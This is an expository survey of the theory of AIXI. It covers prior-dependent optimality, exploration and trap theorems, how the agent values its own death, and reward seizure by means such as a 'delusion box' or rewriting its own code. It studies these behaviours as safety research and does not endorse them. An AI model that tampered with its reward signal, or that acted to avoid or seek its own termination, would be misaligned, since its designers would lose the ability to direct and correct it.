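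### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter's other early result concerns self-optimising policies. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward over a lifetime of m steps approaches the best possible average as m grows. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayesian agent for that class is too. The Bayesian agent has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted average shortfall from the best possible value is no larger than the self-optimising policy's, which goes to zero. No shortfall is negative and every weight is positive, so the Bayesian agent's shortfall also goes to zero in each environment.

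The proof works for any positive prior, and the theorem covers nontrivial classes of environments, such as the ergodic Markov decision processes of the previous section. But the class of all computable environments contains both the heaven-or-hell environment and its mirror image, in which β leads to heaven and α to hell. Whether an agent takes α or β first, it does as well as possible in one of these environments and as badly as possible in the other. No policy is self-optimising in that class, so the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI.

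Leike and Hutter found a problem with each of the proposed notions of optimality. The last two in the table concern whether the agent eventually acts as well as possible given the situation it has reached. The next section discusses this.

| Notion | What it requires | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimality in μ | The highest value in the true environment | The agent would have to know μ in advance |
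| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy has it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The top Legg–Hutter score | It depends on the reference machine |
| Self-optimising | Average reward approaches the best possible in every environment | No policy achieves it in the full class |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Value converges to the best still achievable | No deterministic policy achieves it |
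| Weak asymptotic optimality | The same, but only on average over time | An agent with added exploration can achieve it, AIXI does not |

They conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and objective, and that it is a "relative theory of intelligence", a view they credit to earlier work by Peter Sunehag and Hutter. Their conclusion is right for the full class. The self-optimising theorem still holds if we assume a world without traps, but that assumption gives up the generality AIXI is known for.

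### How authors state the claim

Doubts about AIXI's optimality predate the 2015 paper. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) cited the Pareto and self-optimising results to support the claim that AIXI is universally optimal, but called them "not yet strong enough to allay all doubts". It said the main difficulty was finding a strong notion of optimality that some agent can still satisfy. After Leike and Hutter's results, *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, presented the dogmatic prior among the basic facts about Bayesian agents.

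More recent papers differ in how much they qualify the claim. Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, states without qualification that AIXI is "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising", right after defining it over a universal class of environments. In that class, every policy is Pareto-optimal, and AIXI is not self-optimising. Meulemans and colleagues credit AIXI with the same two properties, which overstates its optimality for the same reason. But they also warn that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally, and they add in a footnote that one can choose the reference machine to make the prior dogmatic.

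*From AGI to ASI* is more careful about optimality, since it ties AIXI's optimality to the prior and calls AIXI the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score "by definition". It notes that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, and allows that the choice may matter in practice. This concedes too little for an agent, because the invariance theorem does not prevent a change of machine from changing the agent's score or actions.

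*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* argues that arbitrarily poor decisions do not contradict the optimality of Solomonoff's method, whose error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large. This defence has a similar gap. It is correct for forecasts, but the dogmatic agent that guesses two bits out of three wrong can do so forever, so its losses have no finite bound, even though its forecast errors stay within one.

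### Optimal by its own beliefs

A defender of AIXI can accept all of this and reply that Bayesians only ever claimed optimality relative to a prior. Acting well under uncertainty means taking the action with the highest expected value given one's beliefs, and no method can guarantee success in a world that its user considered very unlikely. On this view, the choice of reference machine expresses prior knowledge.

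This is a convincing defence of AIXI's decision rule. But whether an agent is safe or capable depends on what it will do in the actual world, and we can infer little about that from its being optimal by its own beliefs.

A short calculation shows how little. Let L be the value that AIXI loses in the true environment μ compared with the best policy there. AIXI chose its own policy over that one, so under its prior, the expected loss in μ cannot exceed the expected gain in all other environments. The loss counts for w(μ) · L, and the gain for at most 1 − w(μ), since values never differ by more than 1. Therefore

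L ≤ (1 − w(μ)) ÷ w(μ).

If the prior gives the true environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI loses at most about 0.01. At a weight of one half, the bound is 1, which is no constraint. An environment whose shortest program is 300 bits long starts with a weight of 2^−300. Experience can raise that weight only if it distinguishes the true environment from the alternatives, and the same bound then applies from that point on. The inert robot's experience never does this while it stands still.

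The Legg–Hutter score is a poor guide to danger for the same reason. The inert robot can have a high score even though it can do little in our world. AIXI's twin sister has the lowest score of all but could still be dangerous, because it has to predict the consequences of its actions as well as AIXI does to avoid as much reward as it can.

AIXI is the most intelligent agent only by a measure that uses the same prior as AIXI. Its intelligence is therefore not enough to show that a superintelligent agent would seize its reward signal, even if AIXI would. The argument has to specify the prior and justify choosing it, or show that reward seizure follows for every universal prior.

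## Why AIXI stops exploring, and what more exploration costs

The last two notions in the table above, strong and weak asymptotic optimality, do not count an agent's losses while learning. AIXI achieves neither under any universal prior, because in some environments it stops exploring too early. Agents that explore more can achieve them, but in a dangerous world the extra exploration eventually destroys or cripples the agent.

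### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

The definitions come from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). V*(μ | h) is the highest value any policy can still reach in μ after the history h. The shortfall of a policy π is V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h).

- **Strong asymptotic optimality.** In every environment of the class, the shortfall goes to 0.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality.** In every environment of the class, the average shortfall over the first t steps goes to 0 as t grows.

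Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. A weakly optimal agent can press the worse button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever, because these presses take up a vanishing share of its time, but a strongly optimal agent cannot follow this schedule.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position onward. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters hell therefore counts as optimal from then on, since no policy does better there.

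No ordinary deterministic program can achieve even the weak version, because another program can compute its next action and give a reward of 1 only for doing something else. The agents below are uncomputable, like AIXI, or choose some of their actions at random, or both.

### Why exploration stops

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Leike gives a short proof that the conjecture is false, using an environment μ with two buttons.

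The "safe" button gives a reward of 1/2. The "search" button sends the agent down a corridor where it never finds anything and gets a reward of 0 at every step, then returns it to the start. The later the agent enters, the longer the corridor. If it enters at step t, the corridor lasts until the total discount weight of future steps has fallen to 1/t of its value at step t. With γ = 0.99, that takes 688 steps for an agent entering at step 1,000 and 1,375 steps for one entering at step one million.

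1. Suppose AIXI searches infinitely often in μ. Each time it enters the corridor at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t.
2. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's forecast of its own value approaches the true value. At these moments the forecast must therefore approach 0.
3. AIXI could instead press the safe button forever, which is worth 1/2 in μ. Because μ is deterministic and true, its weight never falls below the initial w(μ). So pressing the safe button is always worth at least w(μ)/2 under the mixture.
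4. AIXI follows the policy with the highest forecast, so its forecast can't drop below w(μ)/2. This contradicts step 2, so AIXI searches only finitely often.

Let T be a step after the last search. A second environment behaves like μ before T, but from T onwards the search button gives a reward of 1 every time. AIXI receives the same percepts in this environment as in μ, so it never searches after T. It receives 1/2 forever when it could receive 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

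Lattimore and Hutter read Orseau's result as covering every Bayesian agent with a static prior, one that the agent fixes at the start and changes only by Bayes' rule. Other descriptions can make the problem sound like a defect of particular priors. Leike attributes it to the agent relying heavily on its prior early on, then exploring too little to correct the prior's bias. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that AIXI "may cease to explore", depending on its prior and its observations.

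Lattimore and Hutter's result holds for every universal prior. Their proof needs a class that contains every computable environment, a computable discount function that never reaches zero, and a positive prior weight w(μ), which every universal prior provides. The dogmatic prior has to be designed to make the agent fail, whereas this proof takes any given universal prior and constructs an environment in which the agent fails. The theorem gives no reason to think that our world is such an environment.

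### The prior decides when

In a numerical example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe button always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky button either always gives 0, or gives 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onwards. The prior assigns a weight of 1/2 to the risky button always giving 0, and a weight of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, counting from step 0. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

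The risky button already gives reward at step 0 with probability 1/4. Trying it once is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59, which is more than 0.5, so the agent explores. If it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the weight of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the button starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

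The agent would also eventually stop exploring under other positive weights on these environments. A failed try at step i rules out every starting step up to i. The total weight of the remaining starting steps shrinks as i grows, while "never" keeps its own weight, so the agent eventually becomes almost certain that the button is useless. How soon it stops trying the button depends on the prior and on the safe button's reward. The table gives the step from which a single failed try is certain to be the last, if the starting steps share the weight not on "never" in the same proportions as before.

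| Prior weight of "never pays" | Safe button pays 0.5 | Safe button pays 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Step 9 | Step 189 |
| 0.001 | Step 9,989 | Step 189,809 |

An agent that receives low rewards keeps exploring for longer because it has less reward to lose. When the agent stops exploring may matter more for safety than whether it stops. For example, if pressing the risky button after step 5,000 destroys the agent, one of these priors protects it and another may not.

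### Where every mistake can be undone

A prior that covers only ergodic decision processes is the main exception, but only if the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, a condition Leike stresses. With a bounded horizon, which includes ordinary geometric discounting, a prior can lock the agent into bad behaviour even though the agent could undo every mistake.

Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.5, and the right button gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. Pressing the wrong button loses one step's reward and does no other harm. With γ = 0.99, testing the right button once is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the probability that it gives 1 is above about 0.0099. An agent that starts at 0.005 never tests it. If the agent instead weighted the next n steps equally, the test would be worthwhile at any probability above 1/(n + 1). This threshold approaches zero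 as n grows, so the agent eventually runs the test if its prior gives the better outcome any positive probability.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that under the discount 1/(t(t + 1)), no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. This discount makes the agent's horizon grow quickly, because at step t it places half its weight on roughly the next t steps. To rule out a hidden reward, the agent sometimes has to explore for a whole effective horizon, which is the stretch of future steps that carries nearly all the weight. Each such search therefore takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far.

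### Bursts of exploration, Thompson sampling and optimism

The most direct fix is to make the agent explore even when exploring wouldn't increase its expected reward. Lattimore and Hutter built such an agent for deterministic environments and geometric discounting. It normally acts as if the true environment were the first one in a fixed list that fits its history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of log n random actions. These bursts are enough for weak asymptotic optimality, and Lattimore and Hutter expected similar bursts to work for AIXI too.

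The guarantee takes effect extremely slowly. Assuming natural logarithms, the agent starts about 14 exploration bursts in its first million steps and spends around a hundred steps on them in total. Bursts become 459 steps long, the effective horizon for γ = 0.99, only at about step 10^199.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores when there is something to learn:

1. Work out how much information about the environment the agent can expect to gain over one effective horizon if it seeks nothing else.
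2. If this exceeds a threshold, follow the information-seeking policy for that whole horizon.
3. Otherwise act as AIXI would for one step. Then start again, with a threshold that shrinks towards 0 over time.

An agent that only did the second step would be a knowledge-seeking agent, which values information instead of reward. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows slowly enough. Cohen and colleagues explain that its bursts of exploration become rarer because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. The standard weights 2^−K(ν) have infinite entropy, so this explanation requires weights that fall off faster.

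Thompson sampling is an older method for choosing between slot machines. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it as follows:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

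The weight of the true environment never goes to 0, so the agent draws it repeatedly and acts optimally each time. The agent also draws environments that overestimate the available reward, and acting on them reveals the overestimate. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall goes to 0 for any positive prior over a countable class that contains the true environment. This property differs from the weak version above. Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike's thesis leaves open whether it has the weak version.

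An optimistic agent ignores the prior's weights and acts as if it were in whichever environment offers the most reward among those that still fit its history. It drops that environment when the predicted reward doesn't arrive. Cohen and colleagues note that this achieves weak optimality in a restricted set of environments. The restriction makes sense because, in the full class, for any action there is always some unrefuted environment where that action leads to heaven, meaning maximal reward forever.

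The inert robot, which believes with 99% probability that moving leads to hell, shows how much still depends on the prior. Moving once would reveal whether the belief is true, so the expected information gain is about 0.08 bits. BayesExp therefore explores no later than when its threshold falls below 0.08. Thompson sampling has about a 1 in 101 chance per draw of picking an environment without this hell. If each draw lasts 459 steps, the first such pick takes about 46,000 steps on average. For a prior with ε = one in a million, it takes about 459 million steps.

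BayesExp and Thompson sampling remove the prior's influence on long-run performance, but the prior still determines how long the agent waits and what it tries first. If a mistake is irreversible, what the agent tries first can determine the outcome. Optimistic agents don't use prior weights, but their guarantee depends on the chosen class of environments.

A randomised agent can even be strongly asymptotically optimal, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (2019). Their agent, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain from exploratory bursts of various lengths. This probability goes to 0, so the agent's shortfall from the optimal value does too, provided the horizon is bounded.

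### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues then asked what such guarantees require of an agent. They assumed that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. Under this assumption, for any computable behaviour, any number of steps m, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent will carry out that behaviour for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

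The proof uses the same device as Orseau's, an environment that changes just after the agent stops looking.

1. Suppose the agent carries out the behaviour exactly n times and then never again, though it keeps getting the chance.
2. Consider an environment that matches the true one until the behaviour occurs for the (n + 1)th time, and then pays 1 forever. This environment is computable, so it belongs to the class.
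3. The agent sees no difference between the two environments, so it stops after n times in both. In the second, it could reach a value of 1 and its own value stays below that.
4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

(The full proof also covers attempts that the agent breaks off before step m.)

If some recurring situation always offers a course of action with at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent will take that course infinitely often. Its chance of surviving 459 attempts is at most about 1%, and its chance of surviving all of them is 0.

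The only alternative to destruction is that the agent's opportunities to destroy itself come to an end, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital taking away its patients' pens. An advanced agent in the real world that can find no way to destroy itself has also lost most of its other abilities. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, whose opportunities may continue as long as they don't make up a steady share of the agent's steps.

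The theorem does not involve a prior, so it applies to any agent with the guarantee, however the agent obtained it. A better reference machine can at most postpone the agent's destruction. The danger comes from requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment, including those whose rules change at some arbitrary late date. An agent that could safely rule out such changes would not have to repeat a dangerous experiment forever. AIXI cannot rule them out, but it can give them so little weight that it stops experimenting.

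### Experiments in small mazes

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reported the first experiments comparing these agents. The agents moved around a 10 × 10 maze and could sense only whether a wall was next to them. Walking over an empty tile lost the agent 1 point, and hitting a wall lost it 10. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. Each result averages 50 runs with γ = 0.99. The agents planned only 6 steps ahead and simulated 600 futures per decision.

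In one experiment, a simplified AIXI was given two different sets of possible mazes. With the first, it knew the layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, so once it found the dispenser it had nothing left to learn and stayed there. With the second, it was uncertain about every tile. It effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps in both cases, but it explored more of the maze and collected more reward with the second. In one 20 × 20 maze, AIXI settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

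Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, despite its stronger guarantee. It tended to pick a tile, walk there and wait, and it could not plan a route to any tile more than 6 steps away. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents a 10-step horizon and 100 milliseconds per decision. The prior also affected performance. In mazes where the dispenser always gave a reward, an agent whose prior gave more weight to dispenser locations early in a list, which were close to the start, clearly beat AIXI with equal weights on all locations.

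These experiments show that the choice of model and prior changes how much a small Bayesian agent explores. They do not test Orseau's theorem or the theorem about destruction, since the sets of mazes were finite and the mazes had no traps. Cohen and colleagues later added traps that gave a reward of −30 forever, placing one in each cell with probability 0.2. Over 20 runs, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into a trap. An agent that left exploration to a trap-avoiding mentor did better than all three. The comparison did not include AIXI, so it does not show whether AIXI would have avoided the traps by stopping exploration earlier.

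### Is an agent that stops exploring safer?

Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's decision to stop exploring "reasonable behavior", and the abstract of *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* describes it as still the most rational behaviour. Both descriptions are fair if AIXI is judged by its own beliefs. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal under any prior, so the theorem about destruction does not apply to it, but it could still be destroyed.

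AIXI may encounter a danger before it stops exploring. In the risky-button example, the agent presses the button at step 0 because its prior excludes the possibility that the button is fatal. If it is fatal, later caution cannot help. A universal prior does include that possibility, but some reference machines give it too little weight to change the decision.

The agent is also poorly prepared if its circumstances change. Its forecasts become accurate for the behaviour it has settled into, which is a safety advantage while that behaviour continues. But if the safe button stopped giving reward, the agent would have a reason to explore again, and it would choose among untried actions with hardly any evidence about which are dangerous.

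"Untested" is therefore the better description. Arguing that a particular AIXI is safe because it has stopped exploring requires showing that its prior gives enough weight to the dangers of what it has not tried, and that its current rewards will stay good enough to keep it from trying.

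## Whether AIXI avoids or seeks its own death

To decide whether to press a fatal button, an agent needs to assign a value to its own death. AIXI's definition implies such a value without stating it. The mixture ξ is a semimeasure, so after any history the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step. On their interpretation, subtracting the same number from every reward can make an agent that avoids death seek it instead.

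### Death as missing probability

For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the semimeasure loss is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over every possible percept e.

If the only possible percepts have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the loss is the remaining 0.2. It comes from programs that stop producing percepts. AIXI's mixture has to include these programs because no algorithm can tell which programs will keep producing percepts.

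Martin and colleagues call this death because the agent chooses each action after receiving a percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

Death can also be modelled more familiarly, as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Any environment with missing probability has a twin that sends the agent to this state with exactly that probability, and every policy has the same value in both. A policy's value is the sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, and the missing branch adds nothing to that sum in either environment, because it contains no rewards in the original and only rewards of 0 in the twin. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI therefore values the end of its experience exactly as it values receiving the lowest possible reward forever.

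### Subtracting 1 from every reward

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally lowers every policy's value by 1, so the best policy stays the best. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that this is guaranteed only if the environment's probabilities sum to 1. Otherwise, the subtraction affects only the rewards that the agent lives to receive. Death is still worth 0, which is the worst possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best once the subtraction has moved them to between −1 and 0.

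Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain immediate death whenever it can.

The theorems cover only certain death, but the same thing can happen with a mere risk. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 knows that it has two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. Each press of the risky button has a 20% chance of ending the agent's experience, and otherwise gives a reward of 0.4. The value V of pressing the risky button forever satisfies

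V = 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × V),

so V ≈ 0.11. The safe button is worth 0.5, and the agent presses that. Now subtract 1 from every reward. The safe button is worth −0.5. For the risky button, the 0.4 in the equation becomes −0.6, and V ≈ −0.17. The agent now prefers the button that pays less and kills it after five presses on average. In this example, the switch comes once the designer has subtracted about 0.54.

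Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. The proposal is also limited because their theorem assumes an agent that already knows which actions are fatal. (*Golden Handcuffs*, the subject of a later section, instead adds negative rewards to make an agent cautious.)

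### What AIXI learns by surviving

AIXI does not know the true environment μ, so it uses the loss of its mixture ξ to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues show that if μ is computable and never ends, this estimate goes to 0 for the actions the agent takes.

If μ can end, it has a "normalised" version that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. Each time the agent survives a risk, Bayes' rule moves weight from μ to the normalised version. Only the agent's death could be evidence for μ over that version, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

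Suppose the agent with negative rewards gives a weight of 0.9 to the true environment, where the risky button kills with probability 20%, and 0.1 to the twin, where it never kills. The agent initially puts its chance of dying on the next risky press at 18%. If it survives 10 risky presses, its estimate falls to 9.8%, and after 20 it falls to 1.9%, although the true risk is still 20%. At that point, another risky press followed by a return to the safe button is worth slightly less than −0.5, so the agent stops seeking death and presses the safe button forever. Only about one agent in 87 survives long enough to do this. If the true environment had an initial weight below about 0.1, the agent would never press the risky button. The proposed safety device would then depend on the prior as well as on the rewards.

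Martin and colleagues also prove that if μ is computable and the class contains μ's normalised twin, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0 with probability 1 under μ, for any sequence of actions. This is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that presses the risky button forever has no chance of surviving forever, so any claim about its endless histories is trivially true. If endless survival has a positive probability, the true risk also goes to 0 in almost all the histories where it happens. The more informative result is that AIXI's estimate goes to 0 along histories that the normalised twin would produce, even if the true risk stays at 20%.

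AIXI learns nothing from this about actions it does not take. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about what jumping would do, so it learns that it "will live forever" but not that it is immortal. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI will never jump in this example. That is right for an agent that knows the environment, but an AIXI whose prior gives enough weight to a large reward at the bottom would jump at the first step.

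### What the reference machine changes

Every universal prior has some probability missing after every history and action, because some program reproduces the history and then stops. It also assigns some probability to survival, because another program reproduces the history and continues. AIXI is therefore never certain that an action is fatal, so the two theorems about certain death do not apply to it directly.

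The amount of missing probability depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter's method of blending a universal mixture with any chosen environment can put 99% of the weight on a world that ends when the agent takes a particular action, or on one that never ends. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that universal mixtures and the priors obtained by feeding random bits to universal machines form the same class. Choosing new weights this way is therefore equivalent to choosing a new machine.

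Under the dogmatic prior, the effect of changing the reward scale depends on the machine. The inert robot described earlier earns 0.05 for standing idle and gives a weight of about 0.99 to the hypothesis that moving leads to hell. If the end of all percepts replaces hell, the robot still stands idle when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because both outcomes are worth 0. After 1 is subtracted from every reward, the end of percepts is still worth 0, so moving is worth at least −0.0099. Standing idle is worth −0.95, so the robot moves. If the prior had specified hell as an ordinary state with the lowest reward, the subtraction would have lowered that reward to −1, and the robot would have stayed still.

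The claims that AIXI avoids death and that AIXI with negative rewards seeks death are therefore true only for some universal priors. Whichever prior is used, missing probability has value 0, and each risk the agent survives shifts weight towards the normalised twin.

As with on-policy convergence, the limit theorem holds for any prior that gives the twin positive weight, although Martin and colleagues say that their proof relies on the standard Solomonoff prior. They use that prior to bound the total prediction error by a multiple of the twin's Kolmogorov complexity. A different positive weight would change only how quickly the agent becomes confident that it will survive.

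### Ignorance instead of death

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just be a model that makes no further predictions.

In an example from Leike and Hutter's paper on computability, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and the other gives 1 forever if a certain mathematical search succeeds. If the search has no solution, the environment program searches forever and prints no more percepts. If we interpret the end of percepts as death, the agent dies only because a calculation never finishes.

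Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Consider every way of distributing it among the possible continuations of the history where it went missing. Each way gives a complete probability distribution, and so an expected total reward for the policy. The Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, is the lowest of these expected values. For a total reward f that is never negative, the formula is

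∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, over all levels b from 0 upwards.

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the guaranteed probability, under ν, that the total reward is at least b. Missing probability counts towards ν(f ≥ b) only if every possible continuation gives a total reward of at least b, so the integral assigns it the total reward of the worst continuation.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value then equals the usual value, so the risky button is still worth 0.11. After the subtraction, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 forever, and the risky button is worth −0.89 instead of −0.17. The agent still chooses the safe button. Subtracting a constant from every reward can't change the agent's choice, because it lowers every Choquet value by the same amount.

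There are at least two other conventions. Hutter's original definition for an agent with an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter show that such an agent can choose a tiny reward followed by 0 forever over a reward of 1 after which its environment ends. Normalisation, which goes back to Solomonoff, rescales the probabilities of the next percepts so that they sum to 1. The table gives the value of pressing each button forever under all four conventions.

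| Treatment of missing probability | Rewards from 0 to 1: safe / risky | Rewards from −1 to 0: safe / risky | Choice after the subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, worth 0 | 0.50 / 0.11 | −0.50 / −0.17 | Risky |
| Only endless histories count | 0.50 / 0 | −0.50 / 0 | Risky |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst case | 0.50 / 0.11 | −0.50 / −0.89 | Safe |
| Normalised | 0.50 / 0.40 | −0.50 / −0.60 | Safe |

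The normalised agent chooses the safe button only because it gives more reward. If the risky button gave a reward of 0.51, this agent would press it on either scale, despite the 20% chance that no further percept arrives.

Valuing ignorance at the worst case can make the agent less careful. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 either gives a reward of 2 or ends the interaction, with equal probability. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, repeating action 1 is worth 1. Repeating action 2 is worth 2/3 if the end of the interaction is read as death, with zero reward from then on. But the lowest possible reward in this environment is 1, so the Choquet integral treats the end of the interaction as a reward of 1 forever. This raises the value of repeating action 2 to 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

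### How much of the concern for survival is AIXI's own

The choice of convention is still open. Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether environments really end. They prefer counting all rewards received before the end, partly because this makes AIXI easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter say that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-founded normalisation instead. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proves results about approximations to AIXI's predictor that assume no probability is missing, and notes that extending them would require choosing whether to read missing probability as death or as ignorance.

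Reward maximisation alone therefore doesn't make AIXI value its continued existence. The convention and the reward scale determine whether the agent seeks or avoids missing probability, and the prior determines how much missing probability it expects after each action.

The claim that AIXI avoids death depends less on the prior than the claim that it seeks death. AIXI has never experienced its own destruction, so its history fits equally well with the hypothesis that its percepts would stop and the hypothesis that they would continue as blanks with the lowest reward. Only the prior determines how the agent divides its belief between the two. If the end of percepts is interpreted as death, with a value of 0, this division makes no difference when rewards range from 0 to 1, because both outcomes are worth 0. When rewards range from −1 to 0, death is worth 0 and blank percepts are worth −1,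 so a designer who wanted the agent to seek its own destruction would need a prior that strongly favours the hypothesis that percepts stop.

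## Does AIXI seize its reward under every prior?

Reward seizure, also called wireheading, means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing what the designer meant the reward to encourage. AIXI chooses the actions it believes will bring the most reward, and those beliefs start from its prior. It therefore seizes the signal whenever it believes that seizure will bring more reward than anything else. An agent that controls its own reward signal can give itself the maximum reward at every step, but under some universal priors AIXI never comes to believe that seizure is its best option.

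### The delusion box

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, as the online entry *Delusion Box* notes. In 2011, Ring and Orseau described a simple model of a similar idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. An inner environment produces observations and rewards, which pass through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. The box runs a small program that the agent chooses at each step as part of its action. At first the program passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can choose one that leaves the observations alone and replaces every reward with 1. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but note that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world.

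Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone.

1. Setting the box to 1 is worth at least P.
2. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if a world without a box would be perfect.
3. The first value exceeds the second once P is above 1/(2 − r̄).

For an agent that earns 0.7 by honest work, the threshold is about 0.77. The agent may well start using the box earlier, because a world without a box is unlikely to be perfect.

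This is the earlier bound on AIXI's losses in another form. An AIXI that gives its true environment a weight of w loses at most (1 − w)/w, and leaving the box alone would lose it 1 − r̄. The result therefore holds for every universal prior, but only once the agent believes strongly enough in the box. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate of P is as high as the argument needs. Orseau's work on exploration showed that AIXI does not always explore that much.

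Ring and Orseau also considered agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that seek correct predictions, and both use the box. Of their agents, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids using it constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from signals it wrote itself. They also considered a simplified case in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The optimal reward-maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because with the box set to 1, only a change to its code can lower its reward.

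*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the delusion box, where the agent corrupts the information that reaches the reward function, from cases where the agent changes the reward function itself, such as by rewriting its source code. Everitt and colleagues call either kind of tampering an instrumental goal if the agent can do it and it raises the agent's observed reward. Both conditions concern the real world and don't depend on the prior, but the prior does affect whether the agent ever tampers. Everitt and colleagues mention a 1954 experiment in which rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains soon pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat. A rat that had never tried the button would have had no reason to prefer it to food.

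### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason why an agent would try the button at all. Suppose a magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number off the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The number is exactly what the designers care about, so they haven't misspecified anything, but they still need a physical signal to get it to the agent.

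The agent has to learn from experience where its reward comes from. Under the world hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, so the agent must improve the world to raise it. Under the signal hypothesis, Cohen's proximal model, the reward is the number the camera records. Other hypotheses could place the source further along, in the wire to the computer or in a memory cell. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the world and signal hypotheses both predict every reward correctly.

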